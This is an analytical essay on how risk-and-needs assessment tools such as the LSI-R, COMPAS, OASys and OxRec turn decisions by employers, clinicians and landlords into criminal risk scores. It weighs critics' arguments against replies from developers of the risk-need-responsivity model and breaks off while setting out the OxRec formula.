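# Criminogenic needs as institutional labels: how decisions by employers, clinicians and landlords enter criminal risk scores

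## What is a criminogenic need, and how is it scored?

A criminogenic need is a changeable circumstance or trait, such as unemployment or drug use, that is associated with a higher rate of reoffending and that correctional services try to change. The idea comes from the psychology of corrections, and it now shapes how courts, prisons and probation offices in many countries assess people with convictions. The assessor, an officer or psychologist, fills in a form about the person's past crimes, job, friends, family, drinking and so on. The answers give a profile of needs for planning services and, in most tools, a number representing the risk of reoffending. Critics object that several answers record what an employer, a landlord or a clinician decided about the person. Their argument depends a good deal on what the number is and how assessors arrive at it.

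### From criminal history to needs

Static risk factors are predictors of reoffending that no intervention can change, such as age at first arrest or a record of breaking probation rules. Dynamic risk factors can change, and James (2015), in *Risk and Needs Assessment in the Criminal Justice System*, gives having a job and having a stable residence as examples. "Criminogenic need" means almost the same as "dynamic risk factor", but James also counts current age as dynamic, and no programme can treat that. One topic can supply both kinds of factor. For example, a history of drug abuse is static, but current drug use is dynamic.

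For much of the first half of the twentieth century, probation officers, prison staff and psychologists judged risk mostly from their own training and experience. In *Risk-Need-Responsivity Model for Offender Assessment and Rehabilitation*, Bonta and Andrews (2007) call this the first generation of assessment and date the second from the 1970s, when actuarial tools spread. These tools assign points to items that past data link to reoffending. Examples include the Salient Factor Score in the United States and the Statistical Information on Recidivism scale in Canada. Most of the items covered criminal history, because correctional systems already had that information. A drawback was that scores could rise but hardly ever fall, so someone given a point for past drug abuse would still have it after ten years sober.

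Researchers began work on the third generation in the late 1970s and early 1980s, adding questions about a person's current employment, friends and family relationships. The best-known example is the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which Andrews and Bonta wrote. Fourth-generation systems, such as the LSI-R's successor, the LS/CMI, and the American system COMPAS, link the assessment to a case plan and are used to monitor the person until the case closes.

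Needs were added to risk assessments only partly to improve accuracy. In *The Recent Past and Near Future of Risk and/or Need Assessment*, Andrews, Bonta and Wormith (2006) averaged the correlations between assessments and later reoffending, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average was 0.12 for unstructured judgement, 0.36 for the LSI-R and 0.41 for the LS/CMI. The classic second-generation scales, which are based on criminal history, scored about 0.3, but other second-generation scales reached 0.42 in reviews of mentally disordered and sexual offenders. The samples differ too much to rank the scales, but the larger gain plainly came from replacing unstructured judgement with formulas, and adding needs brought a smaller gain, if any. Bonta and Andrews concede that second-generation scales "can suffice" for an agency that only wants to decide whom to lock up or monitor strictly.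 They argue for including needs because people change, and a tool should register that change and show staff what to work on.

### The risk-need-responsivity model

Andrews, Bonta and their colleague Hoge had turned that case into a theory of correctional service in 1990, the risk-need-responsivity model (RNR). Its risk principle tells agencies to match how much service people get to how likely they are to reoffend, so that high-risk people get intensive programmes and low-risk people get little or nothing. Leaving low-risk people alone saves money, and it can also avoid harm. James cites research in which intensive treatment made them more likely to reoffend, perhaps because it disrupted supports they already had or put them in worse company.

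Under the need principle, services should prioritise criminogenic needs over a person's other troubles. Bonta and Andrews illustrate the difference with self-esteem. Raising it without changing someone's attitudes to crime may produce "confident criminals". The responsivity principle concerns method. Services should use cognitive-behavioural techniques, which train people to notice and change habits of thought, and should adapt their delivery to the person, for instance by providing childcare so that a mother can attend.

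*The Risk-Need-Responsivity model* (Bonta, 2023) lists fifteen principles, up from the original three, including one that allows professionals to depart from the others for stated reasons. By then, agencies were using the Level of Service tools more than a million times a year. The authorities in England and Wales drew on the same principles for their Offender Assessment System (OASys).

Researchers disagree about how good the evidence is. Bonta reports a meta-analysis of 374 tests in which programmes that followed all three principles had a mean effect on reoffending of 0.26, expressed as a correlation, against 0.02 for programmes that followed only one. Fazel, Hurton and colleagues (2024), in *An updated evidence synthesis on the Risk-Need-Responsivity (RNR) model*, reviewed 26 meta-analyses and found inconsistent support and mostly poor evidence. They add that the model's developers and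 their circle produced much of the primary research, and that the developers reportedly receive royalties from the tools. McGuire, Seto and colleagues, in *Significantly off target*, reply that all 32 odds ratios in that review favour the model and that 24 of them are statistically significant.

McGuire and colleagues also object that Fazel and colleagues judged the need principle partly by how well total scores predict reoffending. Many LSI-R items are historical, but the principle is a claim about what happens when services treat needs, so testing it requires a profile of problem areas and evidence of change. McGuire and colleagues are right about this. It also follows that evidence that treating needs works does not, on its own, justify adding the needs into a total that a judge reads as a measure of danger.

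### The central eight

RNR's developers group the main predictors of crime into a "central eight". The factors below are worded as in Safer Society's *Checklists* (2026), a training handout that takes them from the 2024 edition of Bonta and Andrews's textbook. The indicators come from James.

| Factor | What an assessor looks for | Work, housing, money, substance use or diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
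| History of antisocial behavior | Early arrest, many prior offences, rule-breaking on conditional release | No (static) |
| Antisocial personality pattern | Impulsive, pleasure-seeking, restlessly aggressive | Close to a diagnosis |
| Antisocial cognition and attitudes | Excuses for crime, hostility to the law | No |
| Antisocial associates | Criminal friends, few law-abiding ones | No |
| Poor family or marital relationships | Poor-quality ties with parents or spouse | No |
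| Low performance in school or work | Low performance, involvement and satisfaction | Work |
| Criminal or disorganized leisure | Little involvement in non-criminal pastimes | No |
| Problems with substance abuse | Alcohol or drug problems, current ones above all | Substance use |

Work and substance use both fall in the lower half, the "moderate four". The developers regard the first four as the major causes of criminal behaviour. The work factor covers how well someone performs at work and how much they get out of it. This differs from James's simpler example of having a job, since a good worker can be unemployed.

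The list omits housing and money. It includes major mental disorder only as a minor, non-criminogenic need, alongside self-esteem and physical health. Andrews, Bonta and Wormith think any predictive value it has most likely reflects antisocial thinking, antisocial personality and substance abuse.

The tools are less strict than the theory. The LSI-R has one section on accommodation and another on finances. Andrews, Bonta and Wormith discuss a study of women under community supervision, many of them poor, in which the financial section and the education and employment section each correlated with reoffending more strongly than the total score did, though the follow-up lasted only six months and relied on the women's own reports. Diagnosis can also enter a score. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, developed from patient files at a maximum-security forensic hospital, includes a diagnosis of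 personality disorder among its items and counts schizophrenia as *lowering* the risk. General risk-needs forms also include questions about depression, trauma and serious mental illness. In *Ten Things Risk/Needs Assessment Is Not*, Tafrate, Mitchell and colleagues explain that the questions are there so that officers can refer people for help, since symptoms are rarely the main driver of offending.

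### Building an actuarial tool

The developers of an actuarial tool start with a sample of people whose later record they can check. For OxRec, a calculator of violent reoffending later adopted in the Netherlands, the sample was 47,326 people who left Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, according to the Dutch validation study, *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*. The developers then choose a follow-up period and an outcome, which is the event the tool should predict. The Dutch researchers followed the original as closely as they could and used a conviction for any violent offence, including robbery and sexual offences, within 12 or 24 months.

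Then the developers look for items that separate those who reoffended from those who did not. Suppose 1,000 people leave prison, 400 of them without a job. Within two years, courts reconvict 200 of the 400 (50%) and 180 of the 600 who had work (30%). Joblessness predicts reconviction in this sample, so it becomes a candidate item whether or not it causes crime.

Each item also needs a weight. In the simplest scheme that Bonta and Andrews describe, a factor earns one point if present and none if absent, and the assessor adds up the points. With three items (several past convictions, current drug use, and no job), the score runs from 0 to 3, and losing a job adds one point to anyone's score.

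A regression formula works differently. It estimates all the weights together, so that joblessness gets credit only for what the convictions and the drug use do not already predict. With invented weights it might read:

log-odds of reconviction = −1.5 + 1.0 (several past convictions) + 0.6 (current drug use) + 0.4 (no job)

The standard formula 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts the result x into a probability. Losing a job raises the estimate from 18% to 25% for someone with none of the three factors, and from 52% to 62% for someone with the convictions and the drug use.

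The final step is to set the cut-offs. On the three-point tool, an agency might call 0 or 1 low risk, 2 moderate and 3 high. The data can show how often people at each score reoffended, but someone has to choose where "high" begins, and that choice can depend on how many people the agency has staff to supervise. Under these cut-offs, the person with past convictions and a drug problem is a moderate risk with a job and a high risk without one. Outsiders cannot always examine such choices. Fazel and colleagues complain in their 2024 review that the LSI-R and LS/CMI are behind a paywall and that it is unclear even to buyers how the developers set the thresholds.

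The exact choice of items seems to matter less than this work suggests. James describes an experiment in which researchers wrote the items of four established tools on slips of paper and drew 13 at a time from a coffee can to make four new tools. The random tools predicted violent reoffending as well as the originals.

Tafrate and colleagues advise probation officers to answer a tool's questions by starting with an interview and checking it against official records, relatives, work supervisors and treatment providers. Where the accounts conflict, the officer decides which to believe. The need recorded on the form may not match how the person lives.

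### Judging the score

Researchers most often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Suppose three people who reoffended had scored 8, 5 and 3, and three who did not had scored 6, 4 and 2. The reoffender has the higher score in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67, compared with the 0.5 that guessing would give.

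Real tools do about as well as that toy example. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people. The LSI-R averaged 0.64. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), used by the US federal probation system, had the highest average, 0.73.

A tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match actual reoffending rates, so if it gives 100 people a 30% risk, about 30 of them should reoffend. If only 15 do, the tool has overstated their risk by a factor of two, but its AUC may still be excellent, because AUC depends only on ranking and doubling everyone's risk leaves the order unchanged. For a judge who reads "30%" on a report, calibration arguably matters more than AUC. Only two of the 36 studies in the 2022 review reported it. Both concerned Static-99,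 a tool for sexual offenders, and in the larger study the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as the researchers observed. Developers can correct a formula to suit a new country's reoffending rate, and *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* reports good performance in 1,770 people for a version of OxRec recalibrated in this way.

Both measures depend on which outcome is counted. If 50 of 100 released prisoners commit an offence within two years, police might arrest 35 of them, courts might convict 25, and 10 might go back to prison. A tool could be perfectly calibrated for any one of these numbers and badly wrong about the other three. The studies that Fazel and colleagues collected in 2022 counted arrests, charges, convictions and returns to prison, over periods from six months to more than ten years. One study of the Ohio Risk Assessment System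 also counted revocations of probation for technical violations, which are breaches of supervision rules that need not be crimes.

### Where the scores go

According to James, American agencies use these tools at nearly every stage of a case. Before trial, courts use risk scores to decide whom to release. At sentencing, a score can help a judge choose between custody and community supervision and set conditions. Prisons use scores to assign security levels, and parole boards use them to decide on release. Probation and parole officers use them to set the intensity of supervision, plan programmes and choose sanctions for violations. In other high-income countries, risk tools can influence the choice of prison, the length of the sentence and restrictions such as electronic tagging, according to the 2022 review.

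A needs score designed for planning services can affect a person's liberty because it is often part of the overall risk score. A point for joblessness gives a probation officer with a training budget a reason to offer job training, but it gives a parole board a reason to keep the person in prison. In *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018), the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts describes the PCRA as a means of improving supervision after conviction and says it has not fully examined the use of risk tools for other purposes, such as sentencing. Even under supervision, a higher risk category can bring closer monitoring and more conditions that a person can break. Tafrate and colleagues, who defend the tools as optimistic because most of what the tools measure can change, have heard officers describe scoring an item as "dinging" the client.

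Needs assessment can also shorten time in prison. The bills that James analysed in 2015 would have let some federal prisoners move to pre-release custody sooner if they completed programmes that lower their risk. Congress enacted credits for completing such programmes in the First Step Act of 2018, which, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Risk and needs assessment*, aims to reform federal prisons and reduce reoffending.

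Some scholars whom James cites would use a short risk tool for decisions such as pretrial release or parole, and a separate needs assessment for choosing services. They argue that needs items can make the prediction worse, and James mentions a Pennsylvania study in which accuracy improved when researchers kept only 8 of the 54 items in a common tool. But if the short tool included only a person's history, a prisoner could not lower the score by finding work or stopping drinking.

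## What do critics mean when they say that institutions make these needs?

Critics mean that institutions can make a criminogenic need in two senses. An institution can change a person's circumstances, as when a company closes a plant and its workers lose their jobs. It can also change what is on a person's record, as when a psychiatrist writes "personality disorder" in a prisoner's file. The diagnosis may not change how the prisoner behaves, but the next assessor will read it and may score it. Critics conclude that a court or parole board that acts on the score may be holding people responsible for what others decided.

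### The argument in four steps

Critics seldom lay the argument out formally, but it has four steps:

1. A recorded need often reports a decision that someone else made. The LSI-R items that van Eijk (2017), in *Socioeconomic marginality in sentencing*, lists include "currently employed", "ever fired" and "reliance on social assistance".
2. That decision depends on more than the person's conduct. A manager choosing between applicants also considers how many staff the firm can afford, whether an applicant has a criminal record, and perhaps an applicant's race.
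3. The tool treats the answer as an attribute of the person. The form generally has one answer for "unemployed", whatever the reason.
4. The score therefore carries the decision, along with any bias in it, to the judge or officer who reads the score.

Suppose two men on probation have the same convictions and the same drug problem, and both apply for a warehouse job. The manager hires one and rejects the other because of his name, and the rejected man finds no other work. A month later, their probation officers fill in a form for each of them. The invented regression formula gives an estimated chance of reconviction of 52% for the man with the job and 62% for the other. The manager's prejudice has added ten percentage points to the second man's estimate, even though both forms are accurate.

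The steps fit some needs much better than others. A person usually needs someone else's agreement to get a job or a tenancy, and only a clinician can make a diagnosis. Heavy drinking is the drinker's own conduct, though an officer may learn of it from a police report. Hostile attitudes to the law are also the person's own, but the assessor enters an opinion of those attitudes on the form.

Gordon and Webb's *'Risk' and the challenges in moving beyond marginalizing frameworks* discusses the work of the criminologists Goddard and Myers, who extend the argument from needs to criminal history. They regard criminal history as the product of subjective decisions by people in the justice system. For example, two teenagers may both smoke cannabis, but only the one whose street the police patrol gets a record.

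### Three claims of different strength

Critics' most modest claim is that information about needs reaches the form through institutions. This is hard to deny, given where officers get their information, but it proves little. Exam grades reach a university through examiners, and they can still be a fair guide to what a student knows.

A stronger claim is that the recording is biased, so that two people who behaved alike get different entries because of race, sex or class. This is a factual question that researchers have to answer separately for each kind of decision, since landlords might discriminate even if probation officers do not.

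Critics' most ambitious claim is that the category "criminogenic need" is itself a political choice. Even if every employer were fair and every form accurate, someone would still have chosen to count a man's unemployment as his need, when they could have counted the local shortage of jobs or firms' refusal to hire anyone with a conviction. More accurate records would not resolve this objection, because it concerns which facts to record and whom to hold responsible for them.

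Van Eijk calls the socioeconomic bias of the tools "built-in". The tools count debt, homelessness and a lack of qualifications as risk factors, so a poor defendant scores higher than a rich one with the same criminal record, even when assessors fill in both forms accurately. Better training for assessors would not remove this bias.

People can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, someone who thinks that employers discriminate widely might still want probation officers to record unemployment so that the officers can help. A person could also object to longer sentences for unemployed people while believing that employers are fair.

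### When a need becomes a risk

The Canadian criminologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat did much to develop the political claim. In a 2005 article on "hybridizations" of risk and need, she argued that corrections had fused two ideas that used to be separate. In everyday speech, a need is something a person lacks and might ask for help with, but a criminogenic need is also a predictor of reoffending. She calls the result the "transformative risk subject", someone the authorities regard as risky but open to change through the right programme. This picture is more hopeful than that of the incorrigible criminal, but it also means that an admission of difficulty can become evidence of danger. A woman who tells her probation officer that she is about to lose her flat may get help with housing, a higher risk score, or both.

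In 2016 Hannah-Moffat argued that some criminal justice processes are themselves dynamic criminogenic risks, since they create conditions for reoffending and officials could change them. A compulsory appointment in the middle of the working day would be a simple example. If it makes people lose their jobs and raises reoffending, it fits the definition of a dynamic risk factor as well as unemployment does, but only the person on probation receives risk points. Gordon and Webb use her term "de-responsibilization" for this imbalance, in which agencies expect individuals to manage their own risk while police, judges and parole boards escape responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. This version of the political claim is probably the easiest to test, because an agency can move the appointments and count the reconvictions.

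The epidemiologist Seth Prins examined a related problem using data on 500 boys from age 7 to 28. According to Columbia Public Health's *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, he concluded that current tools cannot fully separate people's propensities from the fact that the justice system has already criminalised them. He points out that the evidence behind the tools comes entirely from people who were already in that system.

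Goddard and Myers argue that assessments of marginalised young people "transform life experiences rooted in race and class inequalities into individual attributes" that raise their scores. Cunneen, another criminologist whom Gordon and Webb quote, gives the examples of a parent in prison and a lack of stable housing. The argument is strongest for children, since a 14-year-old does not choose their housing or a parent's prison sentence. But a child without a stable home may also need urgent help, which an agency will find hard to provide if it refuses to record the child's housing situation.

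### Punishing poverty

Legal scholars have mostly asked the narrower question of which facts a state may use when it decides how long to imprison someone. Tonry (1987), in *Prediction and Classification*, described an emerging consensus against relying on information about social status. Under it, predictions would rest mainly on the current offence and prior convictions.

Tonry (2014), in *Legal and Ethical Issues in the Prediction of Recidivism*, recounts how the US Parole Commission removed education, family circumstances and employment from its Salient Factor Score. The 1973 version included these factors. The 1976 version left out education and family circumstances, and the 1991 version left out employment as well. The Commission decided that it would be unjust to treat Black Americans more severely because they had, on average, less schooling, weaker employment records and less stable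 housing than white Americans. All three versions included drug dependence.

Tonry objects to treating people differently because of their social class or their lawful decisions about how to live. Van Eijk notes that these objections seem to conflict, since joblessness is beyond a person's control under the first and a free choice under the second. The objections are stronger together. Whether a man is out of work because of circumstances, which is not his fault, or by choice, which is not a crime, he has not earned extra time in prison. If that is right, critics of sentencing need not show that an employer's decision kept him out of work. Tonry would still let officials use such facts to reduce a sentence or assign people to programmes. But in *Predictions of Dangerousness in Sentencing*, Tonry (2019) extends his objection to all prediction instruments, which in his view use information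 that nobody can ethically justify using.

Starr's 2014 paper, *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, argues that using demographic and socioeconomic variables in sentencing violates the Equal Protection Clause, the US Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment by the states. She calls this discrimination "sanitized by scientific language". In later work quoted by Van Eijk, she says that judges who would be embarrassed to say openly that poor people should get longer sentences should not use a score to impose them.

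The test is better than the constitutional argument, or at least more likely to persuade people. Tonry notes that American courts require only a "rational basis" when a law sorts people by factors other than suspect categories such as race or gender. He thinks constitutional challenges to those other factors are very unlikely to succeed. Van Eijk doubts that judges would be embarrassed if they believed the practice made the public safer.

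Van Eijk explains why they might not be embarrassed by drawing on two processes from a theory of inequality by the sociologist Michèle Lamont and colleagues. The first is stigmatisation. When a tool lists unemployment as a risk factor and courts lock up high scorers, unemployed people come to be seen as dangerous, and people with jobs and homes come to seem more deserving of a second chance. The second is rationalisation, in which standard procedures aimed at a goal replace tradition and values. Because a number looks neutral, people stop asking the moral question and ask only whether the number predicts. Van Eijk adds that a cycle can follow. A longer sentence makes it harder to find work and housing, partly because employers and landlords exclude people with records, and this raises the person's score at the next assessment.

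Van Eijk calls her article "largely conceptual", and it has no sentencing data of its own. Raynor (2016), in *Three narratives of risk*, cites contrary evidence from a Dutch study by van Wingerden and colleagues, in which risk-based reports to courts led to more diversion and less controlling sentences. But van Eijk is concerned with who gets diverted, and poor people could still have been left out of an overall shift towards leniency.

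### One name for several things

The New Zealand psychologist Tony Ward and his colleagues make a different criticism of dynamic risk factors, one that is not mainly political. They argue that these factors are composites, which combine possible causes of crime, symptoms of other problems and features of the person's surroundings under one name. A composite of this kind can predict crime well while explaining very little about why it happens.

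The LSI-R's questions on education and employment show how hard it is to separate a person's own conduct from other people's decisions. Whether someone has a job today depends partly on employers. A past firing may reflect theft from the till or a dispute with a bad manager. Leaving school before grade 10 may have been a teenager's choice or a family's. The assessor adds up the answers, so a judge who sees a high subtotal for "education/employment" cannot tell what went wrong or who decided what.

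A supporter of RNR cannot point to the subtotal as a cause, and a critic can say only that employers partly made it.

### The reply from RNR

Andrews, Bonta and Wormith answered their critics sharply in 2006. Hannah-Moffat and Shaw had written that "nothing is a risk in itself" but that anything can be a risk, which the three psychologists called "a postmodern diversion". They also rejected the idea that risk scores are disguised measures of class, ethnicity, gender and age, arguing that RNR assessments predict reoffending better than those categories do.

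Critics start from the definition of a criminogenic need, which doesn't specify who or what caused the need. One man loses his job because the factory closed and another because he turned up drunk. If both are now more likely to reoffend, both have the need, and both could use help finding work. There is also reason to expect unemployment to be linked to reoffending, whatever caused the job loss. *Multivariable modelling of factors associated with criminal convictions among people experiencing homelessness* explains the link with an example from the theory underlying RNR: someone without a job has less to lose by going to prison, and a workplace can reward law-abiding behaviour.

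RNR's defenders deny that the theory blames everything on the individual. The theory locates the causes of crime in the person and in the people they learn from, which is why family and friends are among the central eight. McGuire and colleagues stress its links to other theories of crime, including strain theory, which traces crime to pressures such as blocked opportunities. Andrews, Bonta and Wormith also expect socioeconomic conditions to matter, mostly through a person's attitudes, temperament, companions and past behaviour.

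Many of the needs also describe conduct, such as performance at work, and the developers list social class of origin only among the minor risk factors. Van Eijk reports that Andrews and Bonta distinguish class background, an "ascribed" status that people are born with, from success at school and work, which is "achieved".

Critics also face the question of what would replace the tools. Judges and probation officers knew about defendants' jobs and homes long before anyone scored them. Raynor gives the example of the Children and Young Persons Act of 1969, which based the sentencing of young people in England and Wales on their needs. Without any risk score, the more disadvantaged of two young people who had committed the same offence sometimes got the longer sentence, so that social workers had time to intervene. A formula at least shows which facts count and how much, unless its owner keeps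 it secret, and researchers can test it for bias. Raynor asks critics whether they would prefer to go back to arbitrary and inconsistent judgement. Some of the critics' own allies support his point. The legal scholar Mayson, whom Gordon and Webb quote, argues that in a racially unequal society *any* method of prediction, which would include a judge's intuition, will project past inequalities into the future.

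Finally, people's needs change, and those changes are associated with reconviction. Raynor reports on 360 people on probation in England, Wales and Jersey whose officers completed the LSI-R more than once. Within a year, courts reconvicted 67% of those whose scores rose during supervision, against 42% of those whose scores fell. If the scores recorded only institutional prejudice, they would be unlikely to track later convictions in this way, though this does not establish that the changes in need caused the difference.

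### How the steps hold up

This reply defends the developers' theory better than it defends some of their questions. Of the four steps in the critics' argument, it does the least damage to the claim that recorded needs reflect other people's decisions. Poor performance at work is conduct, but the LSI-R also records whether the person has a job, which is a status, and whether an employer ever fired them, which is a manager's decision. Even performance is usually scored from the opinion of a supervisor or the assessor.

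Institutions' decisions depend to varying degrees on things other than a person's conduct. RNR's defenders can accept this and reply that prediction does not require knowing the origin of a need. The appeal to "achieved" status is a stronger claim, since it suggests that people largely earn their position. Van Eijk objects that parents' status still shapes education and income in Europe and the United States. Raynor more sensibly separates dynamic factors that a person can work on, such as impulsiveness, from those they cannot, such as living in a poor and disorderly neighbourhood that they cannot afford to leave. Unemployment can be either, depending on how many jobs there are. Assessments make little attempt to separate these cases, so they "translate social disadvantage into what look like individual risk factors". A critic who blames every lost job on the employer also fails to separate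 them, by overlooking the person's own conduct.

Strictly speaking, a prediction formula does not treat a need as an attribute of the person, just as insurers charge young drivers more without blaming them for being young. The American scholars Monahan and Skeem say that critics who conflate risk and blame commit a "category error". Van Eijk replies that practitioners conflate them all the time, and she has good evidence in the manuals. The OASys manual describes the tool as helping assessors understand the "why" of offending. "Criminogenic" itself means crime-producing. RNR's defenders also advertise their tools as grounded in a theory of criminal conduct, which is hard to reconcile with saying that the items are only correlates. Critics have the stronger argument here, although their complaint is partly about how people read the tools, which training or a plainer vocabulary might improve.

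The last step, that the score reflects the decision, is arithmetic, because an employer's choice that changes the answer to a scored item also changes the score. The dispute is over whether this matters, given that the item predicts reoffending whatever led to the answer. But even Andrews, Bonta and Wormith write that, without reassessment, it is "not apparent" that the best tools with needs predict better than the best tools built mainly on criminal history. A probation officer can reassess someone every few months, but a court passing sentence often has only one assessment. Prediction is therefore a weaker reason for scoring needs at sentencing, where the stakes are higher, than during supervision.

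Comparing risk scores with unaided judgement does not resolve this problem, because a formula can work without needs. In a Home Office study that Raynor describes, the LSI-R predicted correctly in 65.4% of cases, and a British scale based on age, sex and criminal history did so in 67.1%. But dropping the needs would still leave institutions in the score, because it would give more weight to convictions, and so to the decisions of police, prosecutors and courts that Goddard and Myers complain about. Tonry's preferred predictors would also leave institutions in the score.

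The developers of RNR define needs by prediction partly to avoid arguments that the category is political. They warn that scoring factors unrelated to offending would put people in higher risk classes than necessary. Data also limit what can count as a need, so a committee could not make a trait such as left-handedness criminogenic just by voting for it.

Within those limits, people still choose what to score. The Parole Commission stopped scoring employment out of fairness, and Tonry knows of no instrument that scores race explicitly. Researchers who favour matching programmes to needs disagree about which problems are criminogenic. Hannah-Moffat (2015), in *Needle in a Haystack*, discusses work by Taxman and Caudy, who class problems with employment, housing and education as *non*-criminogenic "destabilizing factors", although work and school are on RNR's own list of eight. Agencies also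 choose whom to score, and correlations cannot show whether they should score a jobless man or the employers who turn him away.

*Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces the first statistical tools for predicting crime, developed from the 1920s to the 1950s, to the ideas and institutions of eugenic criminology, which attributed much crime to inherited defects. This history may help to explain why the forms describe people and not labour markets. It cannot show that a particular item is invalid today, and the LSI-R was based on a very different theory, in which people learn crime from those around them.

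## How does an outside decision become points in a score?

Several other people determine how an employer's or clinician's decision affects a risk score. Someone reports or records the decision, and an assessor matches that report to a definition on the form. The tool's developers have already set how many points the answer adds, and the agency's cut-offs turn the total into "low", "medium" or "high" risk. Any of these stages can increase or reduce the decision's effect, so the same event may move a person into a higher band under one tool and have no effect under another.

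Suppose a restaurant manager dismisses a kitchen porter after an argument about shifts. The porter is on probation, and his next assessment is a month away.

### From the dismissal to the form

The assessor did not see the argument and has to rely on other people's accounts. The porter can explain in the interview that the manager kept changing his hours, but the assessor may not write that down. A colleague who opens the file two years later may then find the dismissal without the reason.

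Fazel, Chang and colleagues developed OxRec without interviews. In *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison* (2016), they used Swedish personal identification numbers to link released prisoners to national registers. Their psychiatric information came from a patient register that covers hospital admissions since 1973 and outpatient care since 2001. A "drug use disorder" in these data therefore meant that a specialist had diagnosed one. A heavy user who had never seen a specialist scored lower than an otherwise identical man who had been referred and diagnosed.

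A coding rule then determines what counts as a yes. OxRec's developers counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security. The Dutch probation services also count voluntary work and looking after one's children. If the porter starts helping at a food bank the week after his dismissal, he counts as employed only under the probation services' rule.

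Changing the definition of a risk factor can also change who decides whether it applies. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* had no diagnoses of alcohol use disorder for its Dutch sample, so it used a routine probation item, "drinking a lot". The Dutch formula takes a weight derived from specialists' diagnoses in Sweden and applies it to an assessor's answer. The item applied to 21% of the Dutch prisoners, close to the 22% of Swedish prisoners with a diagnosis. The similar rates are reassuring, but they do not show that the two methods pick out the same kind of person.

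Some of the answers staff record do not count towards the risk score. NOMS, the agency that used to run prisons and probation in England and Wales, lists which OASys questions count towards the need scales and which towards the predictors of general and violent reoffending. Lussier, Kouassi and Frechette (2025), in *Agency, Criminogenic Risk and Needs, and Recidivism*, followed 14,000 men sentenced in Quebec, where staff use the LS/CMI. Staff recorded financial problems for 37% of the men, mental health problems for 12% and homelessness for 4%, but the researchers measured all three separately from the 43 items that make up the risk score. An eviction can therefore add points on the LSI-R, which has housing items, but not directly on its successor, the LS/CMI.

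### Whose decisions are on the form?

The table matches items from five tools with the people whose decisions may affect the answers. The LSI-R and RISc items are the ones van Eijk names. RISc is the main assessment form of the Dutch probation services. The OASys topics come from Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, which reports that a prison official usually carries out the assessment. Van Eijk gives only the topics for COMPAS.

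| Tool | Item or topic | Whose decision may lie behind the answer | The person's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSI-R | Ever fired | A manager | Conduct at work |
| LSI-R | Reliance on social assistance | Employers who did not hire; the benefits office that approved the claim | Looking for work |
| LSI-R | Unsatisfactory housing | A landlord or housing agency; the assessor, who judges what is satisfactory | Paying rent, choosing where to live |
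| COMPAS | Work, finances and housing | Employers, lenders, landlords | Varies with the question |
| OASys | Accommodation | Landlords, local councils | Keeping to a tenancy |
| OASys | Financial management and income | Employers, benefits offices, creditors | Spending and borrowing |
| RISc | Unemployed/unable to work | Employers; doctors who certify incapacity | Looking for work |
| RISc | No education/diploma | Schools and examiners | Attendance and effort |
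| RISc | Debts | Lenders; courts that impose fines | Spending and borrowing |
| OxRec | Employment | Employers | Looking for work |
| OxRec | Income | Employers, benefits offices | Hours worked |
| OxRec | Drug misuse | A specialist in the Swedish data; a probation worker in Dutch practice | Drug use |
| OxRec | Neighbourhood score | Landlords and housing agencies; the neighbours' employers | Choosing where to live |

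The inputs to the neighbourhood score include the area's median income and its rates of welfare receipt, unemployment and crime (van Dijck, 2022, *Predicting Recidivism Risk Meets AI Act*). If a large firm near the porter's flat closes, his neighbours' job losses can raise his score once the area's statistics are updated, even if he never worked there.

Van Eijk also counts how many items concern a person's social and economic position. The LSI-R has 15 such items out of 54 (28%), of which ten cover education and employment, two cover finances and three cover accommodation. RISc has 15 out of 62 (24%). In the OASys Violence Predictor, a version of OASys for violent reoffending, such factors account for 10 of the 100 points.

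The last figure can't be compared with the other two because it measures points rather than questions. If a tool gave five points to each question about past crimes and one to each question about money, counting questions would badly overstate the influence of money. Van Eijk acknowledges this, and adds that the developers of some tools keep the weights secret. But her counts are also too low for the critics' argument, because they leave out drugs, alcohol and mental disorder, where the judgments of clinicians and assessors matter. She suspects that some of the remaining items, such as those on leisure, also depend partly on having money.

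### The OxRec formula

OxRec's weights are public, so outsiders can calculate how much a single answer affects the score. In *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment for People in the Criminal Justice System*, Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe (2022), who helped develop OxRec, call it the most transparently reported risk tool they know of.

The original team fitted the formula to 37,100 of the Swedish prisoners and tested it on the other 10,226, from other parts of the country. Before the analysis, they sorted the candidate items into three groups by the strength of earlier evidence. The strongest group contained criminal history, age, sex and immigrant status, the middle group contained education, employment, income and neighbourhood, and the weakest contained psychiatric diagnoses. They used Cox regression, a method that estimates how much each factor speeds up or delays an event, here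 a new conviction. Unemployment before prison, low income, a deprived neighbourhood and each kind of diagnosis all raised the estimated risk of violence.

Within two years, 44% of Dutch prisoners had a new conviction of any kind, compared with 59% of Swedish prisoners. The Dutch validation team therefore lowered the starting risk and multiplied all the weights by one scaling factor, but did not re-estimate the individual weights. As a result, joblessness still has the same weight relative to drug use or past violence as in the original formula, which was based on people leaving Swedish prisons in the 2000s.

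For released prisoners and any new offence within two years, the formula is:

risk = 1 − 0.4450^exp(0.8604 × (sum of coefficients − 0.0392))

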